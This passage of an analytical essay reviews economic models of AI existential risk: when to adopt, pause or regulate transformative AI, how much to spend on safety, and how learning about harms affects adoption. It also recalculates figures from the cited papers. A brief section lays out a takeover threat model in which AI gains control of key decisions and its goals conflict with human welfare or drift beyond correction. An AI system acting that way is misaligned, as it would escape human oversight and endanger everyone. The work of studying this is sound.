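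In 2020, Aschenbrenner accepted that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields little. The later version has a similar limit when β is no larger than α, because society can then prevent catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. Speed can't change the final outcome in such a world, but it can change when catastrophe happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when γ for consumption is below 1, an acceleration can shorten civilisation's expected lifespan. Someone who values the centuries before a catastrophe would then have a reason to go slowly.

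### Policy may fail

The falling half of the curve depends on a planner who weighs consumption against survival for everyone. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which introduced the 2020 draft, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the model assumes away conflict and coordination failures. Rival countries may build dangerous weapons even though all would be safer without them. More wealth gives these countries more to lose, but it doesn't by itself produce an agreement not to build them.

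Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024), who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a slowdown lowers total risk only if policy fails severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner.

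They also give an example in which faster technological growth is fatal. Safety measures improve on a timetable that doesn't depend on technology, and the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

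The example applies directly to AI. If safety depends mainly on wealth or on help from better AI systems, faster progress makes us safe sooner. If it depends on treaties, new institutions or experiments that take a fixed number of years, faster progress lets the danger grow faster than safety does. The model allows for both possibilities, and the paper calls for more research on how policy towards risky technologies goes wrong.

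### Today's other dangers may be small

The danger of standing still is proportional to the hazard that remains without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 0.1% a year as an input, and a much lower number would change the practical advice. At 0.001% a year, a thousand years of stagnation would carry a total risk of 1%. In the two-term illustration, combining that state hazard with a transition hazard of 0.4% would make the safest speed one-twentieth of today's, which is above zero but close to stopping.

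Natural disasters can't justify assuming a high annual risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so nearly all of their 0.1% has to come from human activity. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that a world without AI ends up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years at more than 50%. If all of that were extinction, it would imply a hazard of at least 0.7% a year. But a country can recover from economic collapse, and a model of extinction risk should count only the unrecoverable outcomes.

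## Check how each model assumes society learns about the danger

In most of the models discussed so far, society knows how large the risk is. The main exception is Bostrom's version with safety tests. The economists who study regulation treat the danger as unknown, and whether they advise holding back depends largely on where the evidence about it comes from.

Their reasoning resembles real options theory, which treats the freedom to decide later as valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies that theory to companies adopting AI. A company facing an irreversible investment should generally want more than a positive expected return before it commits, because waiting lets it see how the technology develops. But it may learn more from a small pilot than from doing nothing. Society also has to choose between waiting, trying AI on a small scale, and committing to it.

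### If time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) divides the economy into many sectors. Each starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, some sectors that have switched would be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

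The date of a disaster, if there is going to be one, doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. Every year without a disaster therefore makes society more confident, even if nobody is using the technology. In the version behind their numerical example, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and new technology, g_O and g_N are the corresponding growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain the loss from being stuck with the new technology, where D is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output.

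If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and so would the right side. Each sector should then switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one. The model therefore recommends delay only because some sectors may be unable to switch back.

In the example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The table applies the rule to two growth rates for the new technology, assuming no disaster has happened yet.

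| Year | Chance of a future disaster | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption finishes in year 43 with 2.6% growth and in year 59 with 3.8%, close to the published figures of about 40 and almost 60. The faster-growing technology gets its first users sooner, in year 9 instead of year 18, because it overtakes the old technology earlier. But after about year 22, its adoption falls behind that of the slower-growing one.

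Faster growth slows adoption because damage grows with the technology. If a sector's damage is three times its output, the net damage from being stuck with the technology is worth 143 years of current output at 2.6% growth and 1,000 years at 3.8%. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because more of the technology's value lies in the distant future.

This result requires damage that is both large and proportional to the technology's output. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage fixed instead, in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth speeds up adoption. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. The abstract of the 2023 version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* left out the condition that damage must be large, so quotations from it can make the finding sound more general than it is.

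Full adoption would also come sooner with less lock-in. At 2.6% growth, it would come in year 22 if 10% of sectors would be stuck, instead of year 43 if half would be. Testing Jones's 10% growth in this model requires raising the discount rate above 10%, because otherwise the value of the technology becomes infinite.

### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft of the 2025 article, objects to the idea that evidence of harm arrives without anyone using the AI. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In his two-period model of learning by doing, the chance of detecting harm in the first period equals the AI's use as a share of full use, so using a harmful AI at half scale gives a 50% chance of exposing the harm.

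This example uses his equations with invented amounts. Full use brings $100 billion in benefits per period, but there is a 35% chance that the AI is harmful, in which case full use also causes $300 billion in damage per period. Half use halves both amounts. Second-period gains and losses count for 90% as much as those in the first. Without further evidence, full use has an expected value of 100 − 0.35 × 300, or −$5 billion per period, so society would not use the AI.

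Suppose first that use is irreversible, and that time has a 50% chance of exposing a harmful AI by the end of the first period. If society waits, there are three possible outcomes:

- The AI is safe (65%). Society adopts it and gains $100 billion.
- The AI is harmful and society finds out (17.5%). Society never adopts it and loses nothing.
- The AI is harmful and society doesn't find out (17.5%). Society adopts it and loses $200 billion.

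The expected second-period value is 65 − 35, or $30 billion, which is worth $27 billion today. If society can learn about the harm only by using the AI, it still has no reason to adopt it in the second period, so waiting is worth nothing.

Half use costs an expected $2.5 billion in the first period. If society then detects harm, it can't reduce its use, but it can avoid expanding, which keeps the second-period loss at $100 billion instead of $200 billion. Allowing for all three outcomes, half use is worth −2.5 + 0.9 × (65 − 17.5 − 35), or $8.75 billion.

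| First-period use | Irreversible, time reveals harm | Irreversible, only use reveals harm | Reversible, time reveals harm | Reversible, only use reveals harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **27** | 0 | **27** | 0 |
| Half | 8.75 | **8.75** | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Full | −9.5 | −9.5 | 22 | **53.5** |

The values are in billions of dollars, with the best choice in each column in bold. The two irreversible columns differ only in the value of waiting. Changing only the assumption that evidence arrives without use switches the best choice from waiting to limited use. When only use reveals the harm, society would choose 46% of full use if it could choose any scale.

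With irreversible use and the same amounts, the advice changes from no initial use to limited use only when the chance of harm is between about 26% and 37%. Below about 21%, full use is best under either assumption. Above 37%, society shouldn't use the AI in the first period under either assumption, though it might adopt it later if time can reveal the harm.

When use is reversible, the case for learning by doing is much stronger. Society can try the AI at full scale, find out for certain whether it is harmful, and stop if it is. With these amounts, trying it is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm. The formula printed in Gans's draft gives a cutoff of 90% because it has a minus sign where his payoff equation implies a plus.

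Learning from use doesn't always favour faster adoption. At a 23% chance of harm, a society with no way to learn would adopt the AI fully. If use is irreversible but reveals harm, the best first-period use falls to 87%, because society can still withhold the rest if the AI proves harmful. Gans finds more generally that irreversibility makes optimists more cautious, while the chance to learn can persuade pessimists to try the AI.

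Gans's practical advice is closer to limited use than to rapid adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a 2024 column, he accepted that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse and called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn something from early use in a few sectors. The two sides disagree less about the logic than about what researchers can discover before release.

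### Tests before full release

A small trial can combine some advantages of waiting and of using the AI. If using the AI at 1% of full scale exposed harm half the time, the trial in the example would be worth $26.6 billion, even if use were irreversible. That is almost as much as waiting is worth when time reveals the harm. Whether a small trial gives reliable evidence then matters much more than the choice between waiting and use.

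Gans argues that how well testing before release works depends on the kind of harm. Tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way after release. They are less reliable when the harm depends on how millions of people respond. For example, a trial may show that AI makes it harder to assess students without showing whether they eventually learn more from personalised teaching.

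Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles examine who should decide on such trials. In their model, a developer can release an AI to a limited group before deciding on full release. Larger groups are more likely to produce useful evidence, but each additional user adds less than the one before. If testing on 10,000 users is certain to produce a result, testing on 2,500 might have a 50% chance. Some uncertainty remains even after a successful test, because short-run effects can differ from long-run ones.

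*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to reach the best outcome for society, though combining tests with liability for harm came close if the tests were cheap. The May 2026 version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead finds that a regulator can reach the best outcome by limiting the initial release and then using the results to approve or withdraw the AI. Taxes on harm generally fail because developers are more optimistic than society (one who expects no harm also expects no tax) and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

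Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too early if they don't bear all the damage. In one example, a sector can cause damage worth five times its output, but its firm bears only 2.2 times output. With 2.6% growth, firms would complete adoption in about year 30 instead of year 43. One remedy is to keep the AI out of the sectors where it could do the most damage until society has more evidence. A single tax for all sectors can't always do this, because the sectors most dangerous to society may be those where firms have the least to lose.

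Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of limited testing. But their main model assumes that the developer can end the AI's harm by withdrawing it. They represent irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which makes test results useless, so the regulator approves the AI if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. This removes the value of testing as well as the ability to withdraw. In Gans's irreversible case, a small release is still useful because society can decide not to expand it.

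### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow evidence to come from both time and use. In their two-period example, suppose use is irreversible and the two sources reveal harm independently. If time alone has a 10% chance of exposing a harmful AI, the best first-period use is 40% of full scale. At a 25% chance it is 28%, and at 46% or more society should wait. A regulator therefore needs some idea of how much each source contributes to learning.

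Koh and Sanguanmoo's main theorem concerns a regulator who caps how far a firm may scale up in each period. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only its own evidence, and sets the cap there. As evidence arrives, the cap changes. The theorem states that no tax or other rule in the broad class they consider gives society a better guaranteed outcome across everything the firm might know and the preferences it might have. It holds under these conditions:

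- The technology is either good or bad for society. Scaling up increases the benefit if it is good and the harm if it is bad.
- The firm can't reduce the scale once it has increased it.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm is more willing than society to take risks, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the largest gains.
- The regulator can observe the scale and enforce the cap.

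A firm with no extra information will go as fast as the cap allows whenever the available evidence suggests that this is good for society. If a firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it has either learned something discouraging or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Since the firm is more eager than society, a delay that suits the firm also suits society. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know why the firm has slowed down.

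A second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this cap is the only rule that both provides the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. If the regulator did have a reason to replace the rule, a firm might change its behaviour to influence future policy.

The guarantee protects against uncertainty about the firm but not a mistaken estimate of the danger. The regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is bad, and if that probability is too low, the cap will be too loose. The theorem also doesn't establish how strict a limit on AI should be today. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from continued scaling and it caused no significant harm.

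### When the harm is extinction

Learning from use is valuable because society can respond to bad news, but no one could respond if the first clear evidence of danger were everyone's death.

Suppose the AI in the two-period example is lethal instead of costly, again with a probability of 35%. Half use kills everyone in half of the cases where the AI is lethal, or 17.5% of all cases. The survivors can reasonably lower their estimate of the danger from 35% to 21%. But if they then adopt the AI fully, it kills everyone in the remaining lethal cases, which are another 17.5% of all cases. The total risk is 35%, the same as with full adoption at the start, so the trial only delays part of the risk.

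A trial can still help if dangerous systems produce warnings that people survive. If four-fifths of the disasters during the trial were survivable warnings, and society could still stop, the total risk would fall from 35% to 21%. How much experience helps therefore depends on how often a warning comes before the catastrophe and whether people can act on it. Years of using weaker systems safely may reveal little about a stronger system that fails in a new way.

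None of these models was built around extinction. Gans focuses on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the summary of his work in Economic Policy, also limits the argument for delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model to "non-existential risks". Guerreiro and colleagues allow for catastrophic harm, but withdrawing the AI still restores normal life in the next period. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, society continues to receive gains or losses until the final period.

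Even the irreversible harms in these models are usually survivable. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster leaves some sectors stuck with a damaging technology, while the others continue with the old one. Gradual adoption protects society because it exposes fewer sectors. It would not offer this protection if a system in one sector could kill everyone. Yet Acemoglu and Lensman get their 20% chance of disaster by doubling a survey estimate of about 10% for existential risk to include less extreme harms.

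The model's assumption that society learns about the danger as time passes also needs a different justification when the danger is extinction. With 2.6% growth, no sector uses the new technology for the first 18 years, yet society's estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9%. Researchers might learn that much about misinformation without widespread use. But 18 years without running an AI that might cause extinction would be no evidence of its safety unless researchers had spent that time finding ways to test it without putting everyone at risk.

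## Add the option of paying or pausing for safety

Evidence of danger is most useful when people can do something other than reject the technology. Society can spend money on making AI safer, or delay a launch while researchers work on the problem. If either option reduces the risk enough, it can change a model's recommendation from never adopting AI to adopting it after a delay or with spending on safety.

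### How much to spend

In Jones's 2025 model, people divide their income between consumption and safety during a period that ends with a one-time risk of extinction. They choose safety spending x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

Here c is consumption, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, and βV is the discounted value of life after the period. People should keep spending until the next dollar of lost consumption costs as much as the extra chance of survival is worth. Jones rearranges this condition into three factors:

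s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

The share of income spent on safety is s. Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of current consumption.

His risk function can be written as

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × (1 − ξ)^(T×s).

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything.
- φ is the share of that risk that money can remove.
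- ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate.
- T is the length of the period in years, so T × s is the number of years' worth of GDP that society spends.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one-half, the period lasts 10 years, and γ over consumption is 2. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. After ten years of ageing and discounting, that falls to 122 years.

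Solving the equation reproduces Jones's answer of spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% in 65%.

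### A mismatch of units

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the paper's own value of life. In the baseline case in Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

The discrepancy arises because the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. Someone who gives up 15.8% of consumption for a decade loses 1.58 years of consumption, but the equation counts this as 0.158. A life worth 122 years of consumption is worth only 12.2 ten-year periods, so the equation gives survival ten times too much weight.

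The size of the error determines whether any spending is worthwhile. In Jones's equation, the first dollar is worth spending if

T × ln(1/(1 − ξ)) × φδ₀ × βV > 1,

with βV in years of today's consumption. The baseline gives 10 × 0.693 × 0.5% × 122, or 4.2. With consistent units, the T at the front disappears and the result is 0.42. The first dollar spent on safety then buys only 42 cents' worth of survival, and the best amount to spend is zero.

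The next table solves the equation both ways. Each row changes one baseline assumption.

| Case | Jones's equation, % of GDP a year | Consistent units, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 90% of the removable risk | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Initial risk of 5% | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 10% | 39.5 | 15.8 |
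| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 4.9 |

With consistent units, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, or once spending a year's GDP would eliminate more than 81% of the removable risk. In Jones's equation, those thresholds are 0.24% and 15%. Recalculating the simulations with consistent units raises the share of runs with no spending from 33% to about 85%. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% still leaves about half the runs with no spending.

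These corrections apply to the March 2025 version. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. That conclusion can still hold for someone who expects a larger risk. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and at those levels the corrected model also implies heavy spending.

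### How effective is safety spending?

Jones assumes values for φ and ξ because nobody has good evidence for them. He lets φ range from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99, which covers almost every possibility. His slides introduce the subject with the words "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

The shape of the risk function is also an assumption, and it ties the estimated effect of a small programme to the effect of spending an entire year's GDP. Jones suggests in the slides that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, would be easy to justify. That is roughly $280 per person, so at $10 million per life it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. The baseline function implies a reduction of only 0.0012 points. But if the most useful safety projects are cheap and still unfunded, the first $100 billion could reduce the risk by much more than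 that. A modest programme can therefore be worthwhile even if spending a whole year's GDP would not be.

Gan makes a similar point about research time. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe. In one of Gan's scenarios, a regulator limits both the monthly risk and the delay to AI development. Safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, the work takes at least 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months for the entire development process. If research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

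A pause can't be the best choice in Jones's model, because income grows and the danger arrives whatever people do. His slides list slowing down and investing in safety research as a possible use of the money, and his comparison with Covid-19 suggests a way to estimate the cost of slowing down. The United States "spent" nearly 4% of GDP on fighting the pandemic, mostly by giving up economic activity. An AI pause would also mean giving up income, but the model would need to include how the delay changes both income and risk.

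### Paying without slowing down

A developer can also take computing power from customers and use it for safety research, which avoids delaying its next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking computing power from the research that makes AI more capable. Slowing that research gives safety work more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

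In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The developer uses the freed computing power for safety, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller, and development finishes on time. Letting the developer also slow capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

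The comparison can change with the size of the budget and how the computing power is used. If finishing development would not free much computing power for customers, they lose little from a delay, and slowing capability research is the cheaper way to fund safety. Gan bases the scenario on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, rather than on measured effects of safety research. The results show that society may be able to pay for safety without a pause, but not that spending this amount would achieve a 24-point reduction.

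### Ordinary growth and a pause

In Houlden's extension of Jones's first 2024 model, ordinary growth is 2%, a pause is optional, and danger accumulates year by year instead of arriving all at once.

Once society stops using the AI, it still has a future of ordinary growth. Let J(c) be the value of that future when consumption starts at c. Society should keep running the AI only while

(g − g₀) × c × J′(c) > δ × J(c),

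where g and g₀ are the growth rates with and without AI and δ is the annual hazard. The left side is the value of a year of extra growth, and the right side is the expected loss from a year of extra danger.

Ordinary growth, which would happen without AI, can reverse Jones's result. In his original model, with 10% growth from AI, an annual extinction risk of 1% and γ = 2 over consumption, it is best to use AI for 4.5 years. Once 2% ordinary growth is added, society should never start using AI if it discounts the future at less than 7% a year. People will become richer anyway, so AI adds less and extinction would destroy a better future.

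To model a pause, Houlden raises AI growth to 30% and lets the hazard fall from its initial 1% by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original table seemed to show that a pause was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and people either valued extra consumption highly or discounted the future very little. With more sharply curved utility, not pausing was best even at a lower discount rate. This looked like an economic finding, because people who gain little from extra wealth might well gain little from making its source safer.

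In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error that undermined that interpretation, because the corrected results included worthwhile pauses in some cases where the table had none.

The next table shows the best pause, recalculated from his description with the hazard falling at 10% a year. Using a 5% discount rate reproduces his earlier result that ordinary growth cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15.

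| γ over consumption | Discount rate | Best pause | Years of use without and with the pause | Total risk without and with the pause | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.7 years | 72 and 114 | 51% and 54% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.5 years | 3.6 and 4.3 | 3.6% and 3.3% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 2% | 14.4 years | 2.4 and 6.2 | 2.4% and 1.4% | 0.9% |

Comparing the loss and gain from a year's delay would have revealed the false zeros. With γ = 2 and a 5% discount rate, society would run the AI for 3.6 years and face a total risk of 3.6%. A year's delay lowers welfare by 0.36 units, on a scale where a year of life today is worth 6. But it also cuts the risk to a future worth 130 units by about a tenth, a gain of about 0.43 units, so even a short pause is better than none.

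By the same calculation, Houlden's six-month pause raises welfare by about 0.2% with γ = 2 if it cuts the hazard by 10%, whereas his table shows a loss for the more sharply curved utility functions. His correction doesn't cover that table, so its results need rechecking too.

The first row of the table also shows that making AI safer can increase the total risk to society. Each year of use is less dangerous after the pause, so society uses the AI for 42 more years, which slightly raises the total risk. Someone who wants to reduce the chance of extinction would need to limit both how long society uses the AI and how dangerous it is each year.

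Houlden notes that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer. In his formula, however, the hazard falls whenever society waits, and he doesn't include the cost of the safety work needed to reduce it.

### When one model says never to build it

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a much stronger conclusion. Growiec and Prettner divide the road to catastrophe into four steps:

- People develop transformative AI, with probability p₁.
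- It takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂.
- Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, with probability p₃.
- If its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them, with probability p₄.

The total probability of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Setting every step at 50% gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for faster growth, rather than trying to forecast these probabilities.

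The table uses their central assumptions of 30% growth with AI and a 3% discount rate. For utility over consumption, they prefer γ = 1.5. The last column is recalculated using Jones's value for a year of life, which is 6 years of consumption.

| Form of the danger | Accept with γ = 1 if | Accept with γ = 1.5 if | Accept with γ = 1.5 and v(c) = 6 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | It is at least 42 years away | It is at least 196 years away | It is at least 63 years away |
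| One-time risk of immediate extinction | It is below 45% | It is below 0.28% | It is below 16% |
| Extinction after 50 years, plus a 0.003% immediate risk | At any probability | It is below 1.2% | It is below 68% |

One passage of the paper gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but the paper's table and later discussion confirm 0.28%. In another scenario, the annual hazard keeps rising as consumption grows. With γ = 1.5, the planner would then reject the AI unless consumption had almost no effect on the hazard.

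Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from the value of life. The published cutoffs imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum needed for survival, the point where their utility function is zero. The number looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would mean that a person could survive on one dollar a year.

With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. With γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000. People in the model already have nearly all the utility that wealth can provide, so even very fast growth can't justify a small risk. For a one-time risk of 5%, the planner would reject the AI under the paper's value for a year of life and accept it under Jones's.

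Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI development. With log utility, the planner would pay up to 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This result is less sensitive to the value of life, since the payment would still be about 80% with Jones's value.

But the 87.5% is the most the planner would pay for a guarantee, out of the enormous income of a world in which AI has succeeded, and not a recommended safety budget. Unlike Jones's spending rule, the calculation leaves out how much each dollar reduces the risk. To support their conclusion that the world invests far too little in safety, Growiec and Prettner would also need to show that more investment would reduce the risk enough to justify the expense.

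### Does accepting doom weaken the motive to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a high risk can lead people to spend less on safety, because those who expect an early end have less reason to invest in the future.

The argument depends on the difference between one person's death and everyone's. Parents who care about their children can still value a future they won't live to see, but extinction leaves no children to enjoy it. If the population is constant and people care about later generations as much as their own, the discount rate still includes the annual risk of extinction but no longer includes ordinary deaths.

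A benefit 20 years away keeps 82% of its value if the annual extinction hazard is 1%, but only 12% if it is 10%. A high hazard therefore makes a long research programme much harder to justify if people believe that nothing can change the hazard.

Growiec and Prettner recognise an exception to their paradox when people believe that a particular intervention will work. Halving an annual hazard doubles humanity's expected future whether the hazard starts at 10% (from 10 years to 20) or 1% (from 100 years to 200). The paradox is therefore strongest when the danger is unavoidable, whereas in Jones's spending model a larger removable risk justifies more spending. People told only that the danger is high may invest less, but they may invest more if shown an effective way to reduce it.

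### Which recommendations to stop survive

Adopting AI might become the better choice after enough safety work, even in a model where rejecting it is better at today's risk. The table shows how much of the initial risk the work must remove to make adoption better than permanent rejection, not counting the cost of the work.

| Assumptions | Risk cutoff | Reduction needed from 5% | Reduction needed from 10% | Reduction needed from 20% |
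|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 2% | 51% | 76% |
| Jones, γ = 3, 10% growth | 1.9% | 62% | 81% | 91% |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth and halved death rate | 29% | None | None | None |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 and v(c) = 6 | 16% | None | None | 21% |

The cost of safety changes these cutoffs only slightly. In the first row, spending 15.8% of consumption on safety for ten years after adoption would lower the cutoff from 4.9% to about 4.6%. Even a very expensive programme costs little compared with the value of the whole future, so the case for rejection depends mainly on how much risk the programme can remove.

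Pausing can reduce the risk, as spending can, if researchers use the time well. Suppose society can reduce the 10% risk in the first row by 10% a year. In Jones's model, adopting the AI today is still worse than never adopting it, but adoption becomes the better choice after about eight and a half years. The best date is about 22 years away, when the remaining risk is roughly 1%, so the recommendation changes from never adopting the AI to a long pause.

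Ordinary growth lowers the highest acceptable risk by about 2% a year while society waits. If the danger falls more slowly than that, it never drops below this cutoff, and permanent rejection remains the best choice. Permanent rejection also remains best if safety work can remove only half of the 10% risk, because the remaining 5% is still above the cutoff, however much society spends or however long it waits.

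## Count future generations and see what changes

Suppose a superintelligence that is ready today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. A planner using Bostrom's basic formula, which counts only people now alive, would launch today. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival would wait about 22 years. The first planner can ignore the 0.1% because ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year, are so much more common.

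On a person-affecting view, the harm in waiting is that some people die before the launch and miss the longer lives that follow. On an impersonal view, other people will take their places, so the main harm is the risk that a nuclear war, pandemic or other disaster ends civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, but Binder's 2021 model provides a simple version.

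### Binder's rule for when to launch

Binder assumes that a launch either kills everyone or makes humanity permanently safe. The future after a success is so valuable that whatever happens before it hardly matters, so the planner maximises the chance of getting there. If λ (lambda) is the annual hazard from everything except superintelligence, that chance is

P(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives until the launch at time t, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. As before, p0 is today's launch risk and r is the rate of safety progress. When the launch risk has fallen to p, a little more waiting gains r × p through safety work and loses λ × (1 − p) through other disasters. These are equal when

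p* = λ/(λ + r),

which gives a best launch date of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(λ + r)/λ].

In Bostrom's model, people should launch once the risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 and m1 are the death rates before and after a successful launch. Binder's rule is the same formula with λ in place of m0 and with m1 set to zero, because Binder assumes that success removes every later danger.

If risk falls 10% a year, r is 0.105. A death rate of 2.5% then gives a launch threshold of 18.6%, while a background hazard of 0.1% gives a threshold of 0.94%. Risk that starts at 20% falls to the first threshold in about eight months and to the second in about 29 years.

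| Outcome, starting from a 20% risk | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 18.6% | 0.94% |
| Chance that humanity ends before or at the launch | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| People alive today who die of ordinary causes first | 2% | 52% |
| Life expectancy of people alive today | 1,121 years | 692 years |

The last two rows use Bostrom's death rates and leave out other catastrophes. The longer wait cuts the chance of extinction by about 15 percentage points, but about half the people alive today would die before the launch. For any starting risk between 0.94% and 18.6%, launching today is better if only people alive now count, and waiting is better if future generations count too.

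### When the impersonal view favours speed

The 29 years depend on the background hazard, which nobody knows well. Every tenfold fall in it adds about 22 years to the wait.

| Annual hazard without superintelligence | Launch once the risk falls to | Best wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 0.94% | 29 years |
| 0.01% | 0.095% | 51 years |
| 0.001% | 0.0095% | 73 years |

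The thresholds also depend on safety progress. If the launch risk falls by only 0.1% a year, Binder's threshold is 50%, so a planner facing a 20% risk should launch at once. With no progress, any chance of success is worth taking, because a constant background hazard would eventually end humanity anyway. Bostrom's person-affecting cutoff in that case is 97%, so the impersonal view is slightly less cautious.

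An earlier forum post, *differential technological development some early thinking*, applied a simple model to a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk. It found that faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time facing non-AI risks without AI's help. That benefit has to be weighed against any safety work lost by hurrying.

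Binder's assumption that success removes all other dangers also favours launching. If success only halves the background hazard, the threshold falls from 0.94% to 0.47% and the wait rises from 29 years to 36. If AI neither reduces other dangers nor makes life better, the planner should never launch. Making life much better can justify launching again, but no improvement in life can raise the threshold above 0.94%.

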